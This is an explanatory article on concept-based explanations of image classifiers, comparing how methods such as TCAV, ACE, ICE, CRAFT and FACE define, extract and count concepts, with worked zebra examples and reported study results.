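# Concept-based explanations of image classifiers and how many concepts a class needs

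## What a concept is and what is being counted

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "zebra" or "school bus", from a fixed list of classes. Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations whose settings are learned from labelled examples. Reading those settings does not show why a photograph got its label. A concept-based explanation lists the recognisable things, such as stripes, wheels or grass, that the network responds to when it predicts a class, and gives each a number for how much it matters to the prediction.

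Researchers give very different answers to how many concepts a class needs, partly because they disagree about what explanations are for. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because they use "number of concepts" for several different counts.

### From an image to class scores

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, so the result is high where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a diagonal edge. The grid of results from one filter is called a channel. A layer has many filters, and the next layer runs its own filters over the channels they produce. Early layers mostly respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger and more meaningful patterns.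 The numbers a layer produces for an image are called the layer's activations. In most recent networks they are zero or positive, because a step after the filter replaces negative values with zero.

The last steps are simpler than the rest. In networks that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, adapted from existing designs, the final convolutional layer has 1,024 channels, each typically a grid of 14 by 14 values. Global average pooling replaces every grid with its mean, which shrinks about 200,000 numbers to 1,024. A final linear layer then holds 1,024 weights for each of 1,000 classes. For each class it multiplies every mean by the matching weight and adds up the products:

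$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{k,c}\,\bar a_k$$

Here $\bar a_k$ is the mean of channel $k$, $w_{k,c}$ is the weight that links channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is the bias, a constant for class $c$. The logit $s_c$ is the raw score for class $c$. The network predicts the class with the highest logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. ResNet-50, the network used in many experiments on concepts, ends the same way.

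Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Lecture 5* of a Stanford course on computer vision, divide a classifier into convolution and pooling, which extract features, and the final layers, which predict the scores. This can be written as $f(x) = g(h(x))$, where $x$ is the image, $h$ is everything up to some chosen layer and gives the activations, and $g$ is the remainder and gives the class scores. The cut can fall at any layer, but most concept methods put it near the end. A good reason to do so is that if $g$ consists only of averaging and a weighted sum, a channel's weight for a class is the same for every image, and a person could check the arithmetic by hand. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, also tried cuts after successive blocks of a ResNet-50 and found that later cuts gave better concepts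 and more accurate importance scores.

### Heatmaps and concept lists

The older way to explain a prediction is a heatmap, an overlay that marks which parts of the image raised the score. Zhou and colleagues' version shows how close the two kinds of explanation are. Leave out the bias and the division that turns a sum into a mean, and write $a_k(p)$ for the activation of channel $k$ at place $p$ in the grid. The class score is then a double sum, and the order of adding makes no difference:

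$$\sum_k w_{k,c} \sum_p a_k(p) \;=\; \sum_p \sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k(p)$$

Grouping the terms by place, as on the right, gives a heatmap of how much each place adds to the score. Grouping them by channel, as on the left, gives a list of how much each channel adds. A concept-based explanation is the same kind of list, with concepts instead of channels.

A heatmap shows which part of an image a classifier responded to, but not which property of that part. For one photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" lit up the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part. But a bright patch over a ball could mean that the classifier responded to its roundness, its colour or its seams. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) give a case where this matters. Their network labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", and the heatmaps for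 the two classes did not make clear why. The reason became clear when they split both logits into concepts. Four concepts (balls, jerseys, a person in a shirt, limbs) added to both scores, and the classes differed only in what remained. This split is exact because they built the network to make it so, which is not true of an ordinary classifier.

The contrast is less clear than it sounds, because a concept does not come with a name. Researchers usually show people the images or patches where a concept is strongest, often with a heatmap for that concept alone. A label such as "stripes" is a person's interpretation of those pictures.

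### Concepts, concept vectors and importance

In this literature, a concept is a pattern in a network's internal activity that an explanation treats as one unit, ideally one that a person can recognise. The simplest candidate is a single channel. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) treats every neuron in the layer before the final one (after pooling, one number per channel) as a concept, whether or not it means anything to a human. But channels rarely correspond to recognisable things. One channel may respond to several unrelated patterns, and Hoarau and colleagues repeatedly saw several neurons respond to the same pattern.

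Most methods therefore use mixtures of channels. At any place in the grid, 1,024 channels give 1,024 numbers, which together are a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. A concept vector is a direction in that space. It represents a fixed mixture of channels, such as a lot of channel 12, a little of channel 40 and none of the others, and the concept is active to the extent that the activations follow that mixture. A few methods group several directions into a subspace and treat it as one concept. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) covers all of these by defining a concept more loosely, as any function that assigns each image a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present).

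Concept importance measures how much a concept contributes to a class's score. A concept can be present in an image and still contribute little. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard photographed on a lawn, where grass may be a large part of the network's activations but add almost nothing to the "St Bernard" score.

With a linear final layer, a concept's importance is easy to compute. The ICE method, from *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), multiplies the concept's average activation in the image by a weight for the class. This weight combines the concept's vector with the class's channel weights. Importance can also be measured by how much the class score falls when the concept is removed, or how much it rises when the concept is added to an empty image. Kůr and colleagues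 prove that all of these measures give the same number when everything after the concepts is linear. At an earlier layer they can differ, and a concept's importance then depends on which measure is used.

A concept's importance in one image can also differ from its importance for the class. For the class "lemon", Fel and colleagues found that peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images. A single ranking for the class would put peel texture first, which would be wrong for the other 10%, and those images may well include the mistakes that someone wants explained.

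Explanations are also judged on faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what the model computes. Testing it requires a surrogate, a simple calculation that turns the explanation back into a prediction. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, count an explanation as completely faithful when the surrogate returns the model's own output for every image. Completeness is how much of the model's output could be recovered from the concepts alone, using whatever calculation works best. An explanation with correct activations but misprinted importances would still contain all the information needed for completeness, but it would be unfaithful because the sum would be wrong. Concepts found by most methods fall short on both measures to some degree. They rebuild the activations only approximately, and the contributions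 add up to the rebuilt logit, which can be some way off the network's own.

### Different counts under one name

Published numbers of concepts run from two or three to more than sixteen thousand. Much of that spread is a matter of units.

The analyst usually chooses how many concepts the program finds for each class. Zhang and colleagues ran ICE with every multiple of five from 5 to 50. Kumar and Ahuja describe the usual choices as arbitrary (10 for ICE, and 25 for ACE and CRAFT, two other discovery methods). *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) reports that raising the number for the class "police van" produces new concepts and splits existing ones into finer ones. With five concepts, "emergency lights" appeared in a ResNet-50 but not in VGG16, an older network, while with more than five it appeared in both. An analyst who looked for only five could have concluded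 that VGG16 did not use the lights.

Concept pruning reduces the set of concepts in an explanation and leaves the network unchanged, whereas network pruning removes weights or filters from the network. In *MACE*, Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020) looked for 10 concepts in each of ten classes, then discarded those that failed tests of meaningfulness, such as any that responded to more than half of all test images. For photographs of scenes, only two or three useful concepts per class remained. They suggest this is because the ten kinds of scene looked so different that the network needed little to tell them apart. If that is right, the count depends on the set of classes as much as on any one class, and adding a similar-looking scene could raise it.

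Other methods find one set of concepts shared by all classes. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh and colleagues, 2019) looked for 70 concepts in a classifier of animal photographs and ended with 53. One concept can serve many classes, so dividing 53 by the number of animal classes would not give the number of concepts a class needs. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use far larger shared sets, of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

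Yet in the same networks, at most 8, 16 or 32 of those thousands of concepts, depending on the version, can be active at any one place in an image. Different places can activate different concepts, so the total for a whole image may be higher. The same model may therefore be described as having 16,384 concepts or 8, depending on whether the count includes all its concepts or only those that can be active at one place.

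### A zebra in five concepts

Even with the unit settled, the number of concepts depends on what the shortened explanation has to preserve. In an invented example, a classifier with only two classes, "zebra" and "horse", is given a photograph of a zebra. Five concepts fully account for its activations, and the bias is zero.

| Concept | Activation | Zebra weight | Adds to zebra | Horse weight | Adds to horse |
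| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stripes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Legs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Mane | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Grass | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sky | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Logit | | | 6.6 | | 4.85 |

The classifier answers "zebra", by 6.6 to 4.85. Now drop concepts by setting their activations to zero.

Stripes alone are enough to preserve the label, since they give zebra a logit of 4 and horse a logit of 0. Guaranteeing the label for any values of the other four concepts is a stricter requirement. But stripes alone make the decision look less close than it was. They give zebra a softmax probability of 98%, compared with 85% from the original logits.

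To get within 10% of the true zebra logit, the list must include stripes, legs and mane, which add up to 6.0. Stripes and one of the others reach only 5.0. The three also restore the 85% exactly, because grass and sky add the same amount to both classes and cancel out. Reproducing both logits themselves requires all five concepts.

One, three and five are therefore all correct answers for the same photograph. Which concepts stay also matters, because with legs and mane but no stripes, the classifier would choose "horse" over "zebra" by 4.25 to 2.

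Real classifiers show the same gap between keeping the label and reproducing the scores. Kumar and Ahuja gave ICE five concepts per class on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into about a hundred kinds of object. Scores computed from the explanation gave the same top label as the network 98.9% of the time. But their ranking of all the classes was almost unrelated to the network's, with a rank correlation of 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match.

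There are four views on the right number of concepts, depending on what the explanation should preserve. The first puts human use first. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), conclude from studies with people that the upper limit is 32 concepts, while some earlier methods had used 1,197. On the completeness view, which Yeh and colleagues made precise with a formal score, an explanation needs enough concepts to recover the model's output. Hoarau and colleagues want the smallest set that guarantees a prediction, which averaged about 354 of 512 neurons per image for a classifier of cats, dogs and birds. The fourth view sets the number during training. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes classifiers that predict concepts first and then the class from those concepts, with a limit of about five,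 so that "modem" and "radio" share ports and antennas and differ mainly in indicator lights and control knobs.

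## Finding concepts with labels or by clustering image segments

The first methods for finding concepts in a trained network required a person to choose the concepts in advance, such as stripes or wheels, collect labelled pictures of them and search the network's activations for a match. ACE, a method from 2019, finds concepts without a predefined list by grouping segments of the images. In both cases, a person still has a large influence on how many concepts are found.

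### Naming single channels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether single channels match things that people have words for. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. To name a channel $k$, they proceeded as follows:

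1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activations at every place in its grid.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of those activations exceed.
3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image $x$ and mark the area above the threshold. Call this area $M_k(x)$.
4. Compare it with $L_j(x)$, the area labelled as concept $j$, over all images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,j} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_j(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_j(x)|}$$

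This fraction, the "intersection over union", is the number of pixels that lie in both areas divided by the number that lie in either. The channel takes the name of the concept with the highest ratio, if that ratio is above 0.04.

That cut-off looks lax partly because the marked area covers only about 0.5% of all the pixels. If a concept fills 10% of the pixels, a channel that never fires outside the concept still scores only about 0.05. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed how many channels got a name but left the ranking of networks stable.

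The automatic names were decent at late layers and poor at early ones. They were tested on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to recognise scenes. Among channels that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. For names written by other people, the figures were 91% in the last layer and 82% in the first.

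Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual channels match concepts better than random directions do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer, replacing them with 256 mixtures of the originals. The next layer can undo this rotation exactly, so the network can still classify images just as well, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%.

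They also found that tripling the width of that layer to 768 channels produced many more distinct concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts may not help with recognising scenes.

### How many channels make one concept

The rotation experiment shows that single channels match concepts better than random mixtures of channels do, but not whether a well-chosen mixture would match them better still. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested this in *Net2Vec*. For each Broden concept, they learned one weight per channel so that the weighted sum either marked the concept's pixels (segmentation) or predicted whether the image contained the concept (classification). In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the mixture did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts in segmentation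 and 88.1% in classification. Most of the exceptions had few training examples or were very small objects.

To find out how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights, relearned their weights, and repeated this for larger and larger subsets. Classification stopped improving at about 50 of the 256 channels for most kinds of concept, and at about 15 for scenes. Segmentation peaked at 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For materials and parts, using more than 8 channels made the results worse. They attribute this to unstable training, so the figure of 8 may reflect the fitting procedure as much as the network.

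These figures count channels per concept, and they can't be converted into concepts per class because concepts share channels. One channel in the same layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of the channels were each the best single match for at least 20 concepts.

### Testing a concept against a class

Neither of these methods measures whether a concept affects the prediction. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) was designed to do that. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses zebras as its example. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network up to a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept vector $v_j$ is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points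 towards the striped side.

For each zebra photograph $x$, TCAV then computes how steeply the zebra logit rises when the activations move a little way along the vector:

$$S_{j,c}(x) = \nabla g_c(h(x)) \cdot v_j$$

Here $h$ and $g$ are the two parts of the network, as before, and $\nabla g_c$ is the gradient, which holds the slope of the logit for class $c$ with respect to each activation. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which this number is positive:

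$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{j,c} = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : S_{j,c}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

where $X_c$ is the set of images of the class. A score of 1 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit in every zebra photograph, and a score near 0.5 means no consistent effect.

The score uses only the sign of a concept's effect on each image, so a concept that slightly raises the class output for every image scores the same as one that determines every classification. This makes the score a poor guide to which concepts an explanation could leave out. The score also fails late in the network. If only averaging and a weighted sum remain after the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every image, and the score can only be 0 or 1.

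Even a random set of pictures will produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier that produces it, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" failed this test despite having scored high for zebras.

To check TCAV against a known answer, they also trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on images without captions to see whether each had relied on the caption or the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who judged the same question from heatmaps were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

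The random pictures remain a weak point. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) note that an analyst might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so reach opposite conclusions about the same concept. They prove that the variance of the vector shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. The variance of the score may not shrink in the same way, because if an image's sensitivity to the concept is close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can flip its sign and move the image in or out of the count. Their review of earlier work also cites *Explaining Explainability* (2024), which documents concept vectors that change with the layer, with the concept's position in the image and with related concepts that get mixed in. Using more random pictures would not remove these sources of variation.

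### What labelled concepts cost

Labels take work to collect. More seriously, the explanation depends on which labelled pictures are used. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* tested the same network, a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, with two sets of labelled pictures from Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 channels very different names depending on the set (69 according to an appendix). For example, it identified channel 239 as a pool table detector using ADE20k and as a horse detector using Pascal.

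Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the channels responded to both of their names and found that only 7 of the 69 did so strongly. This check is weaker than it sounds because a concept that rarely appears in a collection can't score well there, however the channel responds.

For 32 concepts common enough in both the Pascal and ADE20k datasets, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one TCAV vector on each dataset and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The mean was 0.078 (a table in the same paper gives 0.087), even though the vectors were good at recognising their concepts. For "sofa", the similarity was slightly below zero, although both vectors picked out sofas well. A TCAV score for "sofa" therefore depends heavily on which sofa images the analyst used. The researchers suspect that the cause is the different mix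 of pictures in each dataset. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. When they explained the class "corn field" with a weighted list of concepts, "dog" was among the top concepts with Pascal and absent with ADE20k.

A longer list of concepts would not fix this. The network's final layer was refitted on each collection to reproduce the original predictions, using all the features the network computes and not just the labelled concepts. It matched 63.7% of those predictions on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. No explanation of this kind built from the same pictures could be expected to do better.

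They also found that concepts were generally harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. If a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets and showers, those ought to be easier to learn than bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers to detect each Broden concept from a ResNet-18's features, and scored them by normalised average precision, a measure of accuracy that allows for some concepts being rarer than others. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap was wider for a collection of bird photographs, at 2.3% for concepts such as plumage features and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts in its explanation, which ranged from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%.

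The comparison somewhat favors the classes, because their scores came from the network being explained, which was trained on exactly those classes, while some concepts had little more than ten example images. A network could also use a rough cue for "toilet" that is much less accurate than a good toilet detector. Even so, a list that explains "bathroom" by "screen door" could well reflect which things occur together in photographs instead of what the network computes.

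### Clustering pieces of images

ACE (automated concept-based explanation) starts from the class's own images. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) took 50 photographs of a class and used a program that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour to cut each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. This gives up to 7,250 segments per class. The large segments tend to hold whole objects and the small ones textures.

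They enlarged each segment to full image size, filled the space around it with grey, and ran it through Inception-V3, a network trained on ImageNet. Segments with similar activations should show similar things, so they used k-means, which sorts points into a fixed number of groups, to divide the segments into 25 clusters by their activations. They kept the 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre, then dropped clusters that were too small or came from only a few photographs, such as a cluster of pieces from one patch of grass. Each remaining cluster is a concept. They ranked the concepts by TCAV score, using each concept's segments as the example pictures.

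So the number of concepts is 25 minus the clusters that the filters remove. Ghorbani and colleagues chose 25 because it gave the best results of the options they tried. A clustering method that chooses its own number of clusters typically returned between 30 and 70. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses 10 by default and lets the user change it.

Some of the clusters were informative. For "basketball" the top concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they inspected. The five highest-ranked concepts alone brought accuracy within 80% of its original level, and without them the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had got right. People also found the clusters coherent. Thirty participants tried to spot the odd one out among six pictures, and they were right 99%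 of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled ones. Naming the concepts was harder, and on average only 56% of participants chose the most common word or a synonym.

The clusters can also overlap. In one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores. They should count as three only if the network treats them differently, which Ghorbani and colleagues left open.

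### Cutting where the network responds

ACE segments images by colour, not by what the network responds to, so it can split something the network treats as a whole or form clusters from background the network doesn't use. *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's activations to choose the segments. Its method, ABC, groups channels that are active in similar places in an image and averages each group, giving three to eight maps. It then segments these maps instead of the photograph and crops one rectangle around the most active segment in each map.

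ABC then extracts concept vectors from the crops by matrix factorisation, which the next section explains. It tries between 7 and 20 concepts per class and keeps the number that gives the most similar crops within each concept, on average. It then discards any concept whose crops are too dissimilar and can merge pairs whose vectors are nearly identical. For "volcano", it merged two concepts that both showed clouds and smoke. Across ten ImageNet classes and three networks, 4 to 12 concepts per class remained.

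Bianchi and colleagues compared ABC with CRAFT, which crops squares without regard to the activations. In a matching game, 216 people saw an example crop and chose which of three groups of images showed the same concept. They scored 94.91% with ABC's concepts and 69.33% with CRAFT's. Better cropping may explain only part of that gap. CRAFT ran with its default of 10 concepts per class, some of which overlapped, and a player choosing between two near-duplicates will often pick the wrong one. Merging duplicates would probably have helped CRAFT too.

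The two methods had similar fidelity. When Bianchi and colleagues blanked out concepts in 5,000 images, starting with the most important, the class logit fell in much the same way for both, though removing ABC's top concept caused a larger first drop.

ABC chooses the number of concepts automatically, but only within a range of 7 to 20 that Bianchi and colleagues picked. They also chose the thresholds for discarding and merging by looking at results. The rule for choosing within the range favors concepts whose crops resemble one another, regardless of how much of the class score those concepts explain.

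## Finding concepts by factorising activations

ACE puts every image segment into exactly one cluster, so a segment that shows zebra legs in long grass has to count as either stripes or grass, even if the network responds to both. Factorisation methods drop this restriction by describing the activations at each position in an image as a weighted sum of concept vectors. They look for one set of vectors whose weighted sums approximate the activations across a whole class of images. The analyst still decides how many vectors to look for.

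### The factorisation in ICE

Zhang and colleagues built ICE on non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), an older technique that approximates a large matrix of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller ones. In ICE, the large matrix $Z$ holds the activations from all the images of a class. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid, so each image adds 49 rows of 2,048 numbers to $Z$, one row per grid position.

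ICE then looks for two matrices without negative entries. The dictionary $U$ has $k$ rows, each of them a concept vector with 2,048 entries ($k$ now stands for the number of concepts). The coefficients $H$ record how much of each concept there is at each place. In the notation of Kůr and colleagues, ICE solves

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; H \ge 0} \; \lVert Z - H^{\top} U \rVert_F^2$$

The expression between the bars is the difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The bars and the exponent mean squaring every entry of that difference and adding up the squares.

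No formula gives the best $U$ and $H$ directly. Programs usually start with initial values for one matrix, compute the best values for the other, then use those to update the first. They repeat these steps until the error stops falling.

ICE uses example images to show what a concept stands for. A concept's coefficients in one image form a 7 by 7 map. ICE averages each map, takes the images with the highest averages as examples, and highlights the regions where the map exceeds half of its range. For a new image, ICE keeps $U$ fixed and fits only the coefficients.

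### A factorisation by hand

In an invented example small enough to work through by hand, a zebra photograph produces activations at four positions in three channels, which respond to black-and-white edges, fine texture and green.

| Place | Edges | Texture | Green | Amount of stripes | Amount of grass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Flank in shade | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Flank in sun | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
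| 3. Lawn | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Legs in grass | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first three columns of numbers are $Z$. The last two are the coefficients that reproduce $Z$ exactly from two concept vectors, (2, 1, 0) for stripes and (0, 1, 3) for grass. At place 4, both coefficients are 1, so the vectors add up to (2, 2, 3). The texture channel is part of both concepts, so no single channel could have represented "grass" or "stripes".

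A program has to find these vectors from a poor initial guess. Suppose it starts with only concept A at places 1 and 2, in amounts 1 and 2, and only concept B at places 3 and 4, in amount 1 each. The best vector for A is then (2, 1, 0), which happens to be right. The best vector for B is the average of the last two rows, (1, 1.5, 3), which is grass with some stripes mixed in. The squared error is 2.5.

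Next the program keeps these vectors and refits the amounts. Place 4 now fits exactly, as half of A plus one of B. Place 3 doesn't fit exactly, because B includes some stripes and the program isn't allowed to subtract them. The closest fit is 0.86 of B, which leaves a total error of 1. When the program refits the vectors, B moves to about (0.56, 1.35, 3.21) and the error drops to 0.57. Further passes bring B closer to a multiple of (0, 1, 3), which is pure grass.

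If negative amounts had been allowed, the program would have stopped one step earlier. The lawn is exactly B minus half of A, so the error would have been zero, and the lawn would have been described as "grass and some stripes, minus stripes". When concepts can only add, nothing can cancel the surplus in a mixed vector, and this pushes the vectors towards things that also occur on their own. That is why NMF tends to find parts. However, the images must show the parts in different proportions. If every patch of grass in the photographs had the same amount of stripes in front of it, nothing would lead NMF to separate the two.

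The same example shows how ICE calculates each concept's contribution to a class. Suppose the final layer gives the three channels zebra weights of 3, 1 and 0. The stripes vector then has a weight of 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and the grass vector has a weight of 1. Averaged over the four places, the amount of stripes is 1 and the amount of grass is 0.5, so stripes add 7 to the zebra logit and grass adds 0.5. Applying the final layer's weights to the channel averages gives the same total of 7.5.

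### Clustering and principal components

K-means, the clustering method in ACE, can also be read as a factorisation, in which each place gets one concept in an amount of exactly 1. With two clusters, it would put places 1 and 2 of the example in one cluster and places 3 and 4 in the other. The second cluster's centre would be the blend (1, 1.5, 3), and k-means has no later step to separate it. The clusters depend on the strength of the activations as well as their direction, so with more clusters, k-means could split the shaded flank from the sunny one, although they differ only in how strongly the network responds.

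Principal component analysis (PCA) picks perpendicular vectors one at a time, each capturing as much of the remaining variation as possible. It allows negative numbers. PCA cannot return both stripes and grass in the example, because they share the texture channel and so are not perpendicular. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* reports that, on real photographs, PCA gave the class "basketball" separate vectors for differently coloured shirts but none for the ball, and found the nose twice for "golden retriever".

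Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods within ICE in a study of 157 people. Each participant saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept out of five, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
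| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

People understood NMF's concepts clearly better than PCA's in all three settings. NMF's lead over clustering was statistically reliable only for Inception-V3, so the evidence that people understand its concepts better than clusters is thin. PCA reproduced the network's class scores best, with NMF close behind and clustering last. The case for NMF is therefore that it does fairly well on both measures.

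### CRAFT

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) apply NMF to the activations of image crops. They collect all the images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because someone may want to understand the mistakes. They cut random square crops from these images, enlarge each one to full size and run it through the network. This avoids the grey filling that ACE puts around its segments, and networks trained with modern methods have usually been trained on crops. Each crop's activations, averaged over all positions, become one row of the matrix. The factorisation then works as in ICE, and the crops with the highest coefficients for a concept show what it is.

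CRAFT ranks its concepts by Sobol importance, a measure of how much the class score varies when a concept's amount varies. For "chain saw", the concepts looked like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. In another case, a ResNet-50 had labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and one that corresponded, in the training photographs, to the ski pants of people clearing snow.

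Fel and colleagues argue that ICE finds overly local concepts, so that grass at the top of an image counts as a different concept from grass at the bottom. The factorisation itself seems unlikely to cause this, because ICE treats every image location as just another row and keeps no record of where the row came from.

The more distinctive part of CRAFT is that it can split a concept. Near the end of a network, the activations of images from one class grow more and more alike, because the final layer has to separate whole classes from one another. Different concepts can blend on the way. When a concept is hard to make sense of, CRAFT therefore does the following:

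1. Take the 10% of crops in which the concept's coefficient is highest.
2. Run them through the network only as far as an earlier layer, where they are less blended.
3. Factorise those activations to get sub-concepts.

In a test with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople, participants looked for the odd one out among five crops. Experts found it 70% of the time for concepts and 75% for sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance. Laypeople found it 61% and 67% of the time, a barely significant difference. Participants also chose whether a crop fitted better with the sub-concept or the parent concept, and both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This is limited evidence that the network treats the sub-concept as a unit, since a narrower group will generally resemble its own members more closely either way.

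This procedure has no set stopping point. CRAFT splits a concept when a person finds it unclear, so the final number of concepts depends partly on who examines them.

Finding the best possible NMF is also computationally intractable in general, and the alternating method can reach different solutions from different starting points. Fel and colleagues saw little variation between their runs but warn that they cannot guarantee a unique solution.

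### Adding predictions or names to the factorisation

ICE and CRAFT choose their vectors to rebuild the activations, without using the class scores. A small error in a rebuilt activation can therefore affect a class score if it lies in a direction that the final layer weights heavily, while a large error has no effect in a direction the layer ignores. In the zebra example, an error in the green channel would not change the zebra logit, but the same error in the edges channel would change it by three times the size of the error.

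Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add the predictions to the objective:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; H \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Z - H^{\top} U \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives class $c$, and $q_c$ is the probability it gives when it continues from the rebuilt activations. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they become more different. For example, keeping only the stripes concept raised the zebra probability for the image in the first section from 85% to 98%, which gave a divergence of 0.19. $\lambda$ sets the weight of matching the predictions relative to matching the activations. Because the penalty depends on the classifier, the usual NMF updates no longer work. FACE instead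 alternates small gradient descent steps on $U$ and $H$ and resets any negative entry to zero.

Bhusal and colleagues tested FACE with 25 concepts per class on ten ImageNet classes, five classes from COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) and four attributes from CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces). These are the divergences for a ResNet-34, where lower is better:

| Images | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
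| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| COCO | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| CelebA | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |

FACE should do best here, since it is the only one of the three methods that minimises this quantity. The comparison between ICE and CRAFT is more informative. On ImageNet, ICE rebuilt the activations more accurately than CRAFT (a mean squared error of 0.296 against 0.451) but reproduced the predictions less well, so better reconstruction does not guarantee better predictions. Rebuilding the activations can also change the predicted label. For the COCO class "train", the network recognised every image from the original activations but only 40% of them from CRAFT's rebuilt ones. FACE kept every label in that comparison. It also did better than ICE and CRAFT when Bhusal and colleagues removed or added concepts and measured the accuracy.

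The FACE paper overstates its theoretical argument when it says that a small reconstruction error gives no control over the predictions. Kůr and colleagues prove that it gives some control for a fixed network, because the error in the class scores is at most the reconstruction error times a constant that depends on the layers that follow. FACE's own guarantee is also loose. It limits the total change in the class probabilities to $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is 0.66 for the ImageNet result, while the largest possible change is 2.

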